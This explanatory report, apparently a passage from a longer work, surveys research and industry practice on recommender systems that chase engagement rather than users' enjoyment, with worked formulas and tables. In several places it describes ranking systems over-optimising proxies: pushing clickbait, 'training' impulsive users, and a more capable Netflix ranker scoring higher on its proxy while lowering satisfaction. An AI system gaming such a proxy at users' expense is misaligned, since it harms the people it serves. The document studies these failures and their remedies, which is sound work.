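If a recommender system learns from users' behaviour, users could in principle teach it to make better recommendations by ignoring tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead users must look for this to be worthwhile. In Shirali's example, someone wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs distract them. Their reflective self decides whether to start listening, and their impulsive self decides for how long. The platform has an incentive to recommend the singer's songs because they keep people listening longer.

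Let the listener's reward be r for a distracting song and R for a calm one, where R is larger. They value each future recommendation at δ times the one before it, where δ, the discount factor, is below 1. If they always accept the distracting songs, they get r + δr + δ²r + …, which is r/(1 − δ). If they refuse the first one and the system switches to calm music, they get nothing now and R every time after that, which is worth δR/(1 − δ). Refusing is better only if δ is greater than r/R. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly the number of recommendations the listener takes into account:

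horizon > R / (R − r)

If calm music has a reward of 4 and the singer's songs have a reward of 2, a listener needs to look just over two recommendations ahead to decline the singer's songs. If those songs are worth 3.6, the listener must look more than ten ahead. Listeners therefore need the most foresight when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one they want. Anyone with too short a horizon accepts whatever holds their attention longest, so the system in effect trains them.

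This threshold applies when other people's tastes have led the system to recommend tempting items by default. If enough users want calm music, a listener can get it without much foresight.

A button for signalling disinterest makes the task easier, even if pressing it takes some effort, because users can tell the system what they want without refusing every tempting item. Suppose the singer's songs are worth 3.6 and keep people listening twice as long as calm music does, and the effort of pressing the button is worth −0.1. Under Shirali's formula, the required horizon then falls from 10 to 5.75. But the model assumes that users know exactly how much each item is worth to them and that the system understands their strategy. Real users have to guess whether skipping a song will change anything, so steering the system is probably harder than in the model.

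### Good items that the system never shows

A system that maximises engagement can also fail people who have perfect self-control and judge every title correctly. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a service that shows two items at each visit. Popular items have the same basic value for everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and little to the rest, and the service has to show people niche items to learn who values them. Users choose one of the two items or leave, whichever is best for them at that moment.

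Let V₁ and V₂ be the basic values of the two items, with 0 for leaving. Besbes and colleagues add random variation to each value from visit to visit, of the kind that produces the logit model. The engagement from one visit is the probability that the user plays something, and the utility is the expected value of their best option:

engagement = (e^V₁ + e^V₂) / (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

utility = ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

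The service adds these up over all future visits, giving each visit δ times the weight of the one before. Engagement cannot exceed 1, while utility has no upper limit. Once someone plays something on nearly every visit, finding them something they love hardly changes their engagement.

Suppose comedies are worth 2 to everyone, while operas are worth 6 to one viewer in 20 and −4 to the rest. Two comedies give every viewer an engagement of 0.94 and a utility of 2.76. Two operas would raise an opera fan's engagement only to 0.999, but would more than double the fan's utility, to 6.69.

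To find the opera fans, the service has to replace one of the comedies with an opera for one visit. It can then identify them almost perfectly, because fans pick the opera 98% of the time and other viewers almost never do. But most people have one fewer comedy to choose from, so average engagement on that visit falls from 0.94 to 0.89, and average utility falls from 2.76 to 2.32. The gain to the fans makes up for the lost utility after a little over two further visits. It takes 16 visits to make up for the lost engagement, so someone who measured engagement in a short experiment would conclude that showing the opera was a mistake.

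Looking further ahead encourages exploration, but not always enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, all future visits together count as much as 99 immediate ones. If only one viewer in 200 loves opera, exploring needs the equivalent of about 31 immediate visits to be worthwhile in utility and 177 in engagement, so a service maximising utility would try opera, but one maximising engagement never would.

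Besbes and colleagues find that as a service plans further ahead, a policy that takes utility into account can get close to the highest possible utility while losing little engagement. The policy they recommend starts by showing popular and niche items side by side. This barely reduces engagement because viewers who dislike the niche item can still play the popular one. A service with room for only one item would risk losing much more engagement by showing the niche one.

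Exploration is less of a problem if the service can learn about tastes in some other way, such as from similar users, from searches or by asking. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models a recommender that gets better at identifying each member's favourite title. When it can't identify favourites, it recommends the most popular title. As it improves, it recommends more members' own favourites, and engagement rises because some of those members would have rejected the popular title and watched nothing. Better matching therefore raises both engagement and enjoyment in this model, as it does for the opera fans. How much a service that maximises engagement gains from learning people's tastes depends on how many of them would otherwise watch nothing. If nearly everyone will settle for the popular title, the service has little reason to learn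 what they would prefer.

The lasting rise in use after the sleep-reminder campaign hints that real platforms explore too little.

### Favourites that wear out

In the opera example, one evening is enough to identify a fan. New styles of music may need longer, because people often have to hear them several times before they like them. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a model from the journal article *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (2026), in which enjoyment rises and then falls as a style becomes more familiar. The idea came partly from Knight's experience with Spotify. Dolan's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (2026) reports that Spotify recommended songs Knight loved, then kept recommending the same ones until Knight couldn't stand them.

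A simple curve with this shape is

enjoyment = quality + 4f − f²

where f is how familiar the listener is with the song. Enjoyment peaks when f is 2. Suppose an old favourite has a quality of 0 and a familiarity of 2, while a new song has a quality of 1 and is completely unfamiliar. The listener currently gets 4 from the old song and 1 from the new one. A system that takes engagement as a measure of quality concludes that the old song is better and plays it again. By the time its familiarity reaches 4, the listener gets nothing from it. The new song would have given them 5 if the system had played it enough for them to get used to it.

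One of the two kinds of curator in Knight's model mistakenly treats tastes as fixed when its own recommendations are changing them. In time it stops exploring. It can also alternate between a good item it has overplayed and a poor one it plays just often enough to confirm that it is poor. It never discovers that a rest would make the good one enjoyable again. Its predictions become very accurate because it keeps creating the conditions that make them true, so high accuracy is not evidence that a recommender serves its users well.

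The second curator accounts for how familiarity works but plans only for the short term. It also explores too little, because the benefit of introducing someone to a new style comes after the curator's planning period ends. Knight points out that platforms usually run tests for weeks or months, while tastes in music can take years to develop.

In the model, moderate errors in the system's predictions can make listeners happier, because they hear overplayed songs less often and unfamiliar ones more often. Too many errors lead to poor recommendations. Knight confirmed the pattern in 1,000 simulated runs. This doesn't mean that a platform should degrade its predictions on purpose. Errors help only because the curator isn't doing something it could do deliberately, such as tracking how often each listener has heard a style and pausing it before they tire of it.

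Knight suggests that if Spotify had controlled music discovery in the late 1970s, hip-hop would have done badly in early tests and might never have become popular. Nobody can check this, and the model uses no data from real listeners. The model also assumes that tastes change slowly enough for a platform to miss it. A system that quickly detected falling enjoyment and switched to something else would avoid much of the staleness, though it could still stop recommending new styles too soon.

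### When engagement and quality both help retention

The models so far describe individual users. Cunningham instead looks across items at how engagement and quality each relate to retention. Quality here means something an outsider could assess, such as whether a headline is misleading or a source is trustworthy. Engagement and quality are each positively correlated with retention, but they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with each other.

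Two things can each be positively correlated with retention without being positively correlated with each other. A post can bring people back because it is immediately attractive or because it turns out to be reliable, and attractive posts may be unreliable more often than average.

Let E and Q be an item's predicted engagement and quality, measured in standard deviations from the average. Let α be the correlation between engagement and retention, β the correlation between quality and retention, and ω the correlation between engagement and quality. If all three attributes follow a joint bell curve, the best prediction of retention is

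predicted retention = [(α − ωβ)E + (β − ωα)Q] / (1 − ω²)

Suppose the correlation with retention is 0.3 for engagement (α) and 0.2 for quality (β), and the correlation between engagement and quality (ω) is −0.3. The weight on engagement is then 0.40 and the weight on quality is 0.32. Both weights are larger than the corresponding correlations with retention because items high in one attribute tend to be low in the other, so each correlation understates that attribute's benefit. Even if quality had no correlation with retention, its weight should still be about 0.10.

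For example, ranking by engagement puts a clickbait post with an engagement of 1 and a quality of −1 above a solid article with an engagement of 0.2 and a quality of 0.8. The formula predicts a retention of 0.08 for the clickbait and 0.33 for the article, so ranking by predicted retention would reverse the order.

The signs of the weights can change with the correlation between engagement and quality. If the correlation were 0.8, the weight on quality would be slightly negative, because engagement would already contain most of the information about quality. The choice of weights also matters more when two attributes conflict, because small changes in the weights can then change the feed a great deal, whereas almost any weighting selects the same items when the attributes go together.

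Cunningham infers the signs from experiments. Users with engagement-ranked feeds come back more than users with unranked ones, which means α is positive. Adding some weight on quality increases retention further, which implies that both weights in the formula are positive. For example, Facebook demoted posts with exaggerated headlines or headlines that withheld information. These posts got a lot of engagement, but in most cases experiments confirmed that showing fewer of them increased long-term retention.

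The negative correlation between engagement and quality is less certain. It can appear among the posts people see even if the two are unrelated in the whole catalogue, because a ranking system that penalises low quality will show low-quality posts only if they are exceptionally engaging. A leaked Facebook analysis from 2019 found that low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement, but Cunningham notes that it is unclear which set of posts the analysis covered.

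A weighted combination of engagement and quality can therefore predict retention better than engagement alone, but predicting retention is different from predicting enjoyment. The person with the moreish feed would have kept coming back even as their enjoyment fell from 10 to 1. Correlations can also change once a platform starts acting on them, particularly if creators learn what raises the quality score.

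### Four causes and four remedies

These failures can all appear in a platform's records as high or rising engagement, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

| Cause | The user's situation | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed choice | Expects more from an item than it gives | Accurate descriptions and demoting items that disappoint | Break reminders |
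| Weak self-control | Knows the item isn't worth it and watches anyway | Breaks, no autoplay, choosing in advance | Better descriptions |
| Lack of exploration | Chooses well but never sees something they would love | Trying unfamiliar items alongside safe ones | Asking how much they liked what they saw |
| Satiation | Has had too much of something they used to enjoy | Resting favourites and keeping track of exposure | Ranking by past enjoyment |

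Replacing clicks with watch time, as YouTube did, is a good remedy for misinformed choice, since people often abandon a video that disappoints them. But it could worsen the problem of weak self-control, because the videos people can't stop watching have the longest watch times. Satisfaction surveys can detect both problems, but not a lack of exploration. A viewer who has only seen comedies may honestly report being satisfied with them, and can't rate an opera the service has never shown them.

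Some remedies also conflict. Exploration works best when the screen has room for an unfamiliar item next to a popular one, but each extra thumbnail is another chance for the user to click on impulse. Pausing recommendations of a favourite song helps a listener who is tired of it, but one who still loves it will miss it. A platform therefore has to find out which problem a user has before changing what it shows them, and it can rarely do so from engagement data alone.

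## How recommenders are trained for long-term enjoyment

A service that looks beyond the current visit may have a reason to accept fewer plays today. Suppose a viewer returns after each visit with probability r. Counting the first visit, they make 1 + r + r² + … visits on average, which adds up to 1/(1 − r), so

total expected plays = plays per visit / (1 − r)

In the three-title list, putting the clickbait first (order B, C, A) gets 0.747 plays per visit. If r is 0.90 under this order, the viewer makes 10 visits on average and plays a total of 7.47 titles. Putting the documentary first (A, C, B) gets 0.619 plays per visit, but it gets more plays in total if r under that order exceeds about 0.917, which corresponds to an average of just over 12 visits.

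The documentary-first order gets 17% fewer plays per visit, so it comes out ahead if it cuts the chance of losing the viewer by more than 17%. If r starts at 0.90, that chance must fall from 10% to below 8.3%. If r starts at 0.99, it only has to fall from 1% to below 0.83%, so for a service with loyal users, a very small gain in loyalty can outweigh a large loss of plays.

At the break-even point, the service gets the same number of plays from either order, but the viewer's total enjoyment is −2.3 with the clickbait first and +17.7 with the documentary first. A service that cares only about plays will put the documentary first if enjoyment brings people back strongly enough. Habit can weaken the link between enjoyment and returning, as it did for the user with the moreish feed, which is a problem for every method that aims at retention.

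### Why retention is hard to train on

*Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains that Netflix uses retention as its guiding measure but finds it impractical to optimise alone, partly because the signal is delayed. A member who pays monthly decides once a month whether to stay, so a model trained on renewals has data on last month's recommendations but none on a series that came out yesterday.

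Retention is also noisy. A test needs about 2,500 viewers in each group to detect a fall in the chance of leaving from 10% to 8.3%, using the two-standard-errors rule. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.83% takes about 27,000 per group, although the proportional benefit is the same.

Those figures are for a change to the whole list. The effect of a single title is far harder to detect. Suppose 95% of members renew each month, and one disappointing title lowers a member's chance of renewing by 0.05 percentage points. A test would need about 1.5 million members per group to detect that, and the service would have to repeat the test for every title.

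Even a large test can mislead if it ends too soon, because a new ranking changes which users stay. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a service that constantly gains and loses users. Suppose the service gains ten clickbait fans and ten documentary fans a day, and each day keeps 95% of its clickbait fans and 90% of its documentary fans. It settles at 200 clickbait fans and 100 documentary fans. A new ranking that swaps the two retention rates will eventually reverse those numbers, but a test in the first few days would still measure mostly clickbait fans. Ma argues that results from such a transition are biased estimates of how the system will perform once the mix of users has settled.

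### From clicks to watch time

Platforms rely on proxies for long-term enjoyment, and much of the work is finding better ones. In March 2012, YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that time watched would replace clicks as the leading signal for recommendations. It compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel.

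Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) follows Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of recommendations, whose team had used machine learning to maximise clicks. Views had surged, but someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. They would then try more videos, and the system counted each click as a success.

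On the day of the switch, views fell by about 20%. The number of visitors held steady, and watch time rose. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. In a post that August, YouTube described the target as the time a viewer would spend on the suggested video and the ones after it. The company later extended the change to search, as Adweek reported in *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

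A rise in watch time is weak evidence of success when watch time is the new target. The steady number of visitors is somewhat better evidence, because it suggests that people didn't stop visiting when clicks fell. Neither figure measures how much viewers enjoyed what they watched.

The switch could work well for the three-title list. A service that ranks by expected minutes multiplies each title's acceptance probability by the time people watch after playing it.

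| Title | Acceptance probability | Minutes watched per play | Expected minutes per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the documentary | 0.3 | 40 | 12 |
| C, the comedy | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| B, the clickbait | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |

This gives the order A, C, B, which is also the order of enjoyment. But the documentary ranks where it does partly because it is long. A superb ten-minute documentary would score only 3 and drop below the comedy. And if the clickbait video delayed the promised scene until the 25th minute, and viewers waited for it, it would score 15 and rank first. Ranking by the share of a video that people watch favors short videos instead, since a thirty-second video is easier to finish than an hour-long one.

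### Finding behaviour that predicts return

A platform can look for behaviour that comes before people return, rather than guess which behaviour matters. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues did this at Pinterest, a site where people collect images called pins, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). They studied what people did on a given day if they had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before it. About 4% of these people were active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after it. They compared about 1,000 measures of what people did on that day to see which ones predicted this change.

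Raw counts were misleading because people who see more pins do more of everything. Wang and colleagues therefore divided each person's actions by the number of pins they had seen, and subtracted that person's usual rate. Someone who usually clicks on 5 of the 100 pins they see, but today clicks on 20 of 500, has made four times as many clicks, but their click rate has fallen from 5% to 4%.

After this adjustment, more clicking went with a lower chance of becoming a regular user, instead of a higher one. Light browsing across many topics showed the same reversal. Saving pins, following a trail of related pins and exploring several topics in depth went with a higher chance both before and after the adjustment. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for pins that lead to such activity later in the session and penalises pins that people open and close within a second. In live tests, these changes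 improved measures of engagement and retention.

The predictions were only modestly accurate. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, the model could pick out the regular user 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The evidence is also observational. Someone planning a wedding will save a lot of pins and come back often, and the wedding explains both. Showing other people the pins that wedding planners save wouldn't necessarily bring them back.

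### Netflix's proxy rewards

Netflix combines several kinds of feedback into a proxy reward, a score for how well a recommendation turned out. In Pan and colleagues' example, a member plays a recommended series, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up, and each action could add to the reward. They say that a simple reward of 1 for a play and 0 otherwise is a strong baseline, but that optimizing it too heavily promotes clickbait.

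The most informative feedback often comes late or never. A Netflix member may take weeks to finish a series, and many members never press the thumbs-up button. If Netflix waited for all the feedback, its ranker would be out of date and especially bad at recommending new titles, so Netflix predicts the missing feedback.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a play, plus 2 for finishing and 3 for a thumbs-up. One evening, a member watches two episodes of a documentary series, and a separate model predicts a 60% chance that they will finish it and a 20% chance of a thumbs-up. The provisional reward is 1 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.8. A member who abandons a clickbait title after two minutes might have chances of 5% and 1%, for a reward of 1.13. Netflix can train on these figures the next day, and the predictions improve as more feedback arrives.

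Pan and colleagues accept that the predictions add no new information, since they come entirely from behaviour that Netflix has already observed. They argue that the predictions are still useful because engineers can reason more easily about a simple function of thumbs-ups than about a complicated function of early viewing patterns, and can adjust it for biases in who gives feedback. But if people who give feedback have different tastes from the majority who don't, the model has few examples of how that majority would have responded.

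Netflix has also found that improving a ranker can make members less satisfied. When engineers improve a ranker's inputs or design, it often scores higher on the proxy reward in tests on past data, but then has no effect or a negative effect on long-term measures in an A/B test. A more capable ranker is better at finding titles with high proxy scores, including titles whose scores don't reflect long-term satisfaction. Pan and colleagues address this by keeping the better model and revising the reward, which makes designing the reward a cycle of guessing, training and testing with no obvious end.

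Netflix's GenRec ranker learns from rewards in a different way. During training, the model assigns each title a probability of being the one the member chose, and the training process adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −w₁ log p₁ − w₂ log p₂ − …

Here each p is the probability the model gave to a title that a member chose, and w is that example's weight. Li and colleagues take the weights from separate reward models, which estimate how strongly each kind of engagement is associated with returning to Netflix, exploring more of the catalogue or watching steadily over time.

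Suppose the records contain 600 plays of the clickbait and 300 of the documentary, from members with identical histories. With equal weights, the model would learn probabilities of 67% for the clickbait and 33% for the documentary. If each clickbait play has a weight of 0.2 and each documentary play a weight of 2, the weighted totals are 120 and 600, and the model learns 17% and 83%. It then ranks the documentary first, even though members played it half as often.

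GenRec's four-week test replaced the whole ranker, so its small gain is not evidence for the weights in particular. The weights also serve other purposes, such as giving games and live events enough exposure alongside films. And if devoted members happen to like documentaries, watching documentaries will appear to make members devoted, even if it has no such effect. In early experiments, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on the rewards themselves, did better than supervised training, but Li and colleagues judged it too expensive for now.

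### Early signs of a lasting habit

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to weeks later. It measures success by the number of days someone listens to a show in the 60 days after first trying it. In a sample of 8.77 million first tries, the average was about three days, including the first.

A new show has no 60-day record, so Spotify's earlier system gave all new shows the same default value. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn which new shows were good without waiting for that record. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a system has to try options to learn which give the best results.

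The method uses older shows to learn how listening in the first few days relates to listening over all 60 days. Suppose past shows averaged 3 active days, and those whose listeners returned on 0.2 more days than usual in the first week ended up with 1 more active day in total. A new show with that first week should get an estimate of 4. If only a few dozen people have tried it, half of its apparent advantage may be luck, so a cautious estimate would be 3.5. The estimate moves closer to the new show's own data as more people try it and more days pass. In Spotify's data, ten days were enough for fairly accurate predictions.

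Zhang and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones in simulations based on real listening records. One rated each show only by whether people came back on the second day. It kept making serious mistakes however long it ran, so second-day return is a poor proxy for a lasting habit. The other waited for full 60-day results and did about as badly until those results began to arrive. When one new show replaced an old one every day, as in a real catalogue, waiting never helped. The new method's losses were less than half those of either alternative.

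Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test on a home-page shelf of unfamiliar podcasts. Both groups' systems ranked shows by

score = chance of trying the show × expected active days if tried

If the three titles were podcasts, the documentary, with 5 expected active days, would score 1.5; the comedy, with 3 days, would score 1.2; and the clickbait, with 1.2 days, would score 0.72. The groups differed only in whether the estimates of active days used early signals.

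| Change per time Spotify showed a podcast | New shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| People trying the show | Up nearly 30% | Down slightly |
| Active days over 60 days | Up over 50% | Up 7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | Up over 50% | Up over 10% |

These effects are very large for an A/B test, and the method now ranks podcasts for hundreds of millions of listeners. Across all shows, Spotify got slightly fewer first tries but more lasting listening. Both systems were already designed to increase 60-day listening, so the test measures the benefit of learning sooner. It counts only listening that began on the shelf, so some of the gain may have come from people listening less to other podcasts.

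Counting active days favours shows that come out often. A daily news podcast can get 60 active days and a six-part series about six, even if listeners would rather give up the podcast than the series. A show that starts slowly and wins people over in its third week will also look worse than it is, unless past shows followed the same pattern. Spotify's stated aim is to help people form listening habits, but people can keep up a habit after they stop enjoying it.

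### Choc and Kale

The methods so far score each recommendation separately, but satisfaction rises or falls over many recommendations, and a system could plan for that. In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) study this with a deliberately simple model. A platform can recommend "Choc", which is engaging now but makes people less satisfied with the platform over time, or "Kale", which is less engaging but makes them more satisfied.

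The platform can't see satisfaction, s, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the user's past exposure, p. Each Kale adds 1 to p and each Choc subtracts 1, while older exposures gradually fade:

new p = βp + 1 after Kale, or βp − 1 after Choc

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

Engagement is the user's satisfaction, s, multiplied by the item's immediate attraction. Suppose β is 0.9, τ is 0.25, and the attraction is 10 for Choc and 6 for Kale. A new user with a p of 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5, so engagement is 5 for Choc and 3 for Kale. If the platform keeps recommending the same kind of item, Choc has the higher total engagement for the first five recommendations, and Kale overtakes it on the sixth.

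| Share of recommendations that are Choc | Long-run engagement per recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| One in ten | 5.6 |
| Half | 4.1 |
| All | 0.8 |

The best mix contains a little Choc. Mladenov and colleagues find that Kale is the better recommendation when satisfaction is low and Choc is better when it is high. This policy makes sense for a platform that values satisfaction only because it raises engagement. Once users are satisfied enough, such a platform gains engagement by giving up some of that satisfaction.

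In practice the change is far slower than in this example. Mladenov and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering the quality and number of advertisements changed people's willingness to click over months. They estimate that a recommender's policy can affect users over tens of thousands of interactions, so the long-term effect of any one recommendation is tiny compared with the immediate difference in engagement. When they simulated a system that observed satisfaction with some error, its estimates of the long-term value of Choc and Kale were nearly equal except at the highest levels of satisfaction.

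Their remedy is to make the system stick to one kind of recommendation for a while. If choosing Choc once lowers long-term reward by 0.02 and the system's estimates are off by 0.5, it can't detect the difference. Choosing Choc 50 times in a row lowers the reward by about 1, which it can detect. The system then can't switch quickly when a user's state changes, but Mladenov and colleagues prove that the loss is limited if satisfaction changes slowly. Giving the system a small penalty for each switch has a similar effect and is more flexible. These results come from theory and simulation, and real items aren't labelled as Choc or Kale.

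### What happens after a click

YouTube's Learned Ranking Function sorts videos by the rule for impatient viewers. It uses records of what users did next to estimate each video's lift, which is its advantage over abandoning the page.

The return probability shows why lift can turn a platform against clickbait. Take a service that counts only plays, and suppose a returning viewer will play about 6 more titles. If r₀ is the chance of returning after leaving without a play, and rᵢ the chance after playing title i, then

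lift = 1 + 6 × (rᵢ − r₀)

The 1 is the play itself. With an r₀ of 0.90 and the usual continuation probability of 0.7, the three titles might look like this:

| Title | Chance of returning after a play | Lift | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the documentary | 0.96 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
| C, the comedy | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| B, the clickbait | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.17 |

Each play of the clickbait loses the service more future plays than it adds, so the service should drop the clickbait even if enjoyment isn't one of its goals.

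YouTube's version measures satisfaction instead of counting plays. Wu and colleagues say the measure resembles one in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Xu, Badam and colleagues, 2021), which uses surveys because the answers contain information that viewing records lack. One small neural network learns to predict how much satisfaction users get after abandoning a page, and another learns to predict how much more they get after clicking on a given video. Learning this difference directly, rather than predicting both totals and subtracting, raised long-term satisfaction by 0.12% in a live test.

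The system also combines satisfaction with secondary goals in a weighted sum. Improving the model used to upset the balance among these goals. One change to the model's design moved a secondary measure by 13.15%. After YouTube began recalculating the weights automatically, the same change moved it by only 1.46%.

Wu and colleagues train the system on the past few days of behaviour, so it can't learn about harm that takes months to appear, such as a gradual loss of trust in thumbnails. A user's mood can also inflate a video's lift. People who click on something are often in the mood for a long evening of viewing and would have found another video anyway, so comparing them with people who abandoned the page overstates how much satisfaction the video caused.

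### The timing of return visits

The timing of people's visits might help to show whether they return on impulse or because earlier visits were worthwhile. *System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, treats users as having an impulsive and a reflective side. It assumes that a gripping session creates an urge to return that soon fades, while a useful session creates a weaker urge that lasts longer.

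In their model, the rate of visits at a time t after a single session is

rate = μ + α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

The rate would be μ without the session. The average number of extra visits that the session directly triggers is α₁ through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. Each pull fades at its own speed, β₁ or β₂. With several past sessions, their effects add up. In their simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If time is in days, a mostly gripping session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) and a mostly useful one (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) have these effects:

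| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, gripping | Extra visits per day, useful |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Half a day | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each of the two sessions directly triggers half an extra visit on average, so a platform that only counted visits would value them equally. But they differ in when people come back. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a platform with enough data on when users return can work out how much each user gets from different kinds of content.

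In simulations, recommending items by this estimate gave users the highest usefulness possible in the model. A system that mixed the two motives gave them almost half as much when what gripped them conflicted even slightly with what they valued. But the method could not separate the two motives when they faded at the same speed.

The method needs a great deal of data. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would blur the individual differences the method is meant to find. Their proof also assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real recommenders respond to every visit.

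The model leaves out addiction, in which an urge to return can last for months, so it would count such an urge as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against using the model to maximise daily active users, since a platform could do that by making every session so gripping that people keep returning on impulse.

### Asking people whether they will return

A more direct approach is to survey users. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a question that Meta showed after videos on one of its platforms. Users rated how likely they were "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this", choosing from five answers between "very unlikely" and "very likely". Meta's older questions are about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests. The new one is about what users intend to do, because psychologists have found that people's intentions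 predict their behaviour well.

The researchers tested the wording on eight people, who thought aloud as they answered. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they then collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, while other users answered the two older questions. The survey appeared after randomly chosen videos, including skipped ones, so that the answers didn't only cover videos people had liked enough to watch.

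Answers to the new question correlated with answers about whether videos were worth people's time (0.63) and with answers about interests (0.58). The correlation with "worth your time" was stronger for practical subjects such as learning and DIY, and the correlation with interests was stronger for subjects such as celebrities and fashion.

Bakhshi and colleagues tested how well each question predicted whether people would return to watch videos the next day. A model based on users' past and same-day behaviour was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer to the new question raised this to 83%. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%, and an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment.

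Neither of the older questions significantly improved the predictions. This weakens the case for using retention as a proxy for enjoyment, because "was this video worth your time?" is the closest of the three to a question about enjoyment. A single good or bad video may not affect whether someone returns the next day, or people may return to things that they don't consider worth their time. Answers to the new question can't show which explanation is right, because someone who expects to return out of habit can honestly answer "very likely".

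Meta can't survey everyone about every video, so it trained a simple model to predict how people would answer, using their behaviour and information about the video. If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost in the ranking. If it is below 0.38, the video loses points, and the lower the prediction, the more it loses. Videos in between keep their original score, because the prediction is too uncertain to act on.

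| Measure in a 14-day A/B test | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% |
| Like rate | +0.17% |
| Skip rate | −0.19% |
| Reported content | −1.4% |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% |

The margin of error for sessions per user was ±0.026, so the gain in retention was only just distinguishable from zero. Complaints fell by a much larger and clearer margin, which suggests that the model was better at finding videos people disliked than videos that would bring them back. The live system also uses predicted answers, which contain less information than the real answers that raised accuracy to 83%.

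Bakhshi and colleagues adjusted for users who didn't answer by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, based on age, region, time on the platform and activity. This corrects only for differences Meta can measure. If people who are fed up with the app are less likely to answer than others of the same age and activity, the results will still look too positive. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish that users benefit in the longer run.

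### LessWrong gives up some clicks

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, is too small to run tests on millions of people. It used a commercial service called Recombee to recommend posts on its front page. Click rates were 20–30% higher in the test group than in the control group, but *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* reports that the system achieved this by showing people the posts with the most clickbait-like titles, such as "If you weren't such an idiot..."

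Readers can vote posts up or down after reading them, but these votes did not solve the clickbait problem. Recombee's system already received data on votes and on whether readers had scrolled as far as the comments, and it still favoured clickbait. Voting was rare, and readers voted on the clickbait-like posts at least as much as on others. They also voted less on older posts, perhaps because a vote no longer seemed to matter.

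The developer responded by restricting what the system could choose. Half of the posts it recommended had to be more than a year old, 30% between 30 days and a year old, and only 20% less than 30 days old. The developer also made the system rotate its recommendations so that the same few top posts didn't keep appearing. The click rate fell, but LessWrong accepted this because the alternative was to let the site drift towards clickbait.

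A post's age is a poor guide to its quality, and the developer calls the method very crude. If it works, it does so by forcing the system further down its list, past the posts that are best at attracting clicks. The developer judged the results partly by reading the recommendations, and rated their quality 7 out of 10. This is one person's opinion, and a large platform couldn't check its recommendations that way for every user. But a quota doesn't depend on predicting anyone's satisfaction, so it still applies however well a ranking model predicts clicks.

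## How creators and platforms respond to the incentives

The training methods described so far are ways to choose among existing titles. A ranking also affects what people make next, because creators learn what the system rewards. Whether platforms then change what they reward depends on how they earn money.

### Creators who can add quality or tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a single recommendation. Each creator makes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and how much into gaming, meaning tricks that raise engagement but annoy users. In the simplest version of the model,

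engagement = quality + gaming

enjoyment = baseline + quality − gaming / tolerance

creator's cost = quality + price × gaming

The baseline is how much users enjoy an item made with no effort, and the tolerance is how well they put up with tricks. The price of gaming is below 1, so gaming is always the cheaper way to raise engagement. The platform recommends the item with the most engagement, excluding any with enjoyment below zero because users would refuse them. The creator of the recommended item earns 1, and every creator pays their own costs.

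Suppose there are two creators, the baseline and the tolerance are both 1, and gaming takes no effort. Each creator adds gaming until users are barely willing to watch. An item with no quality reaches that point at a gaming level of 1. To attract more engagement, a creator must add more gaming, and users will refuse the item unless each extra unit of gaming comes with an extra unit of quality, so the two rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if gaming takes some effort and all users have the same tolerance, an item with more gaming never has less quality.

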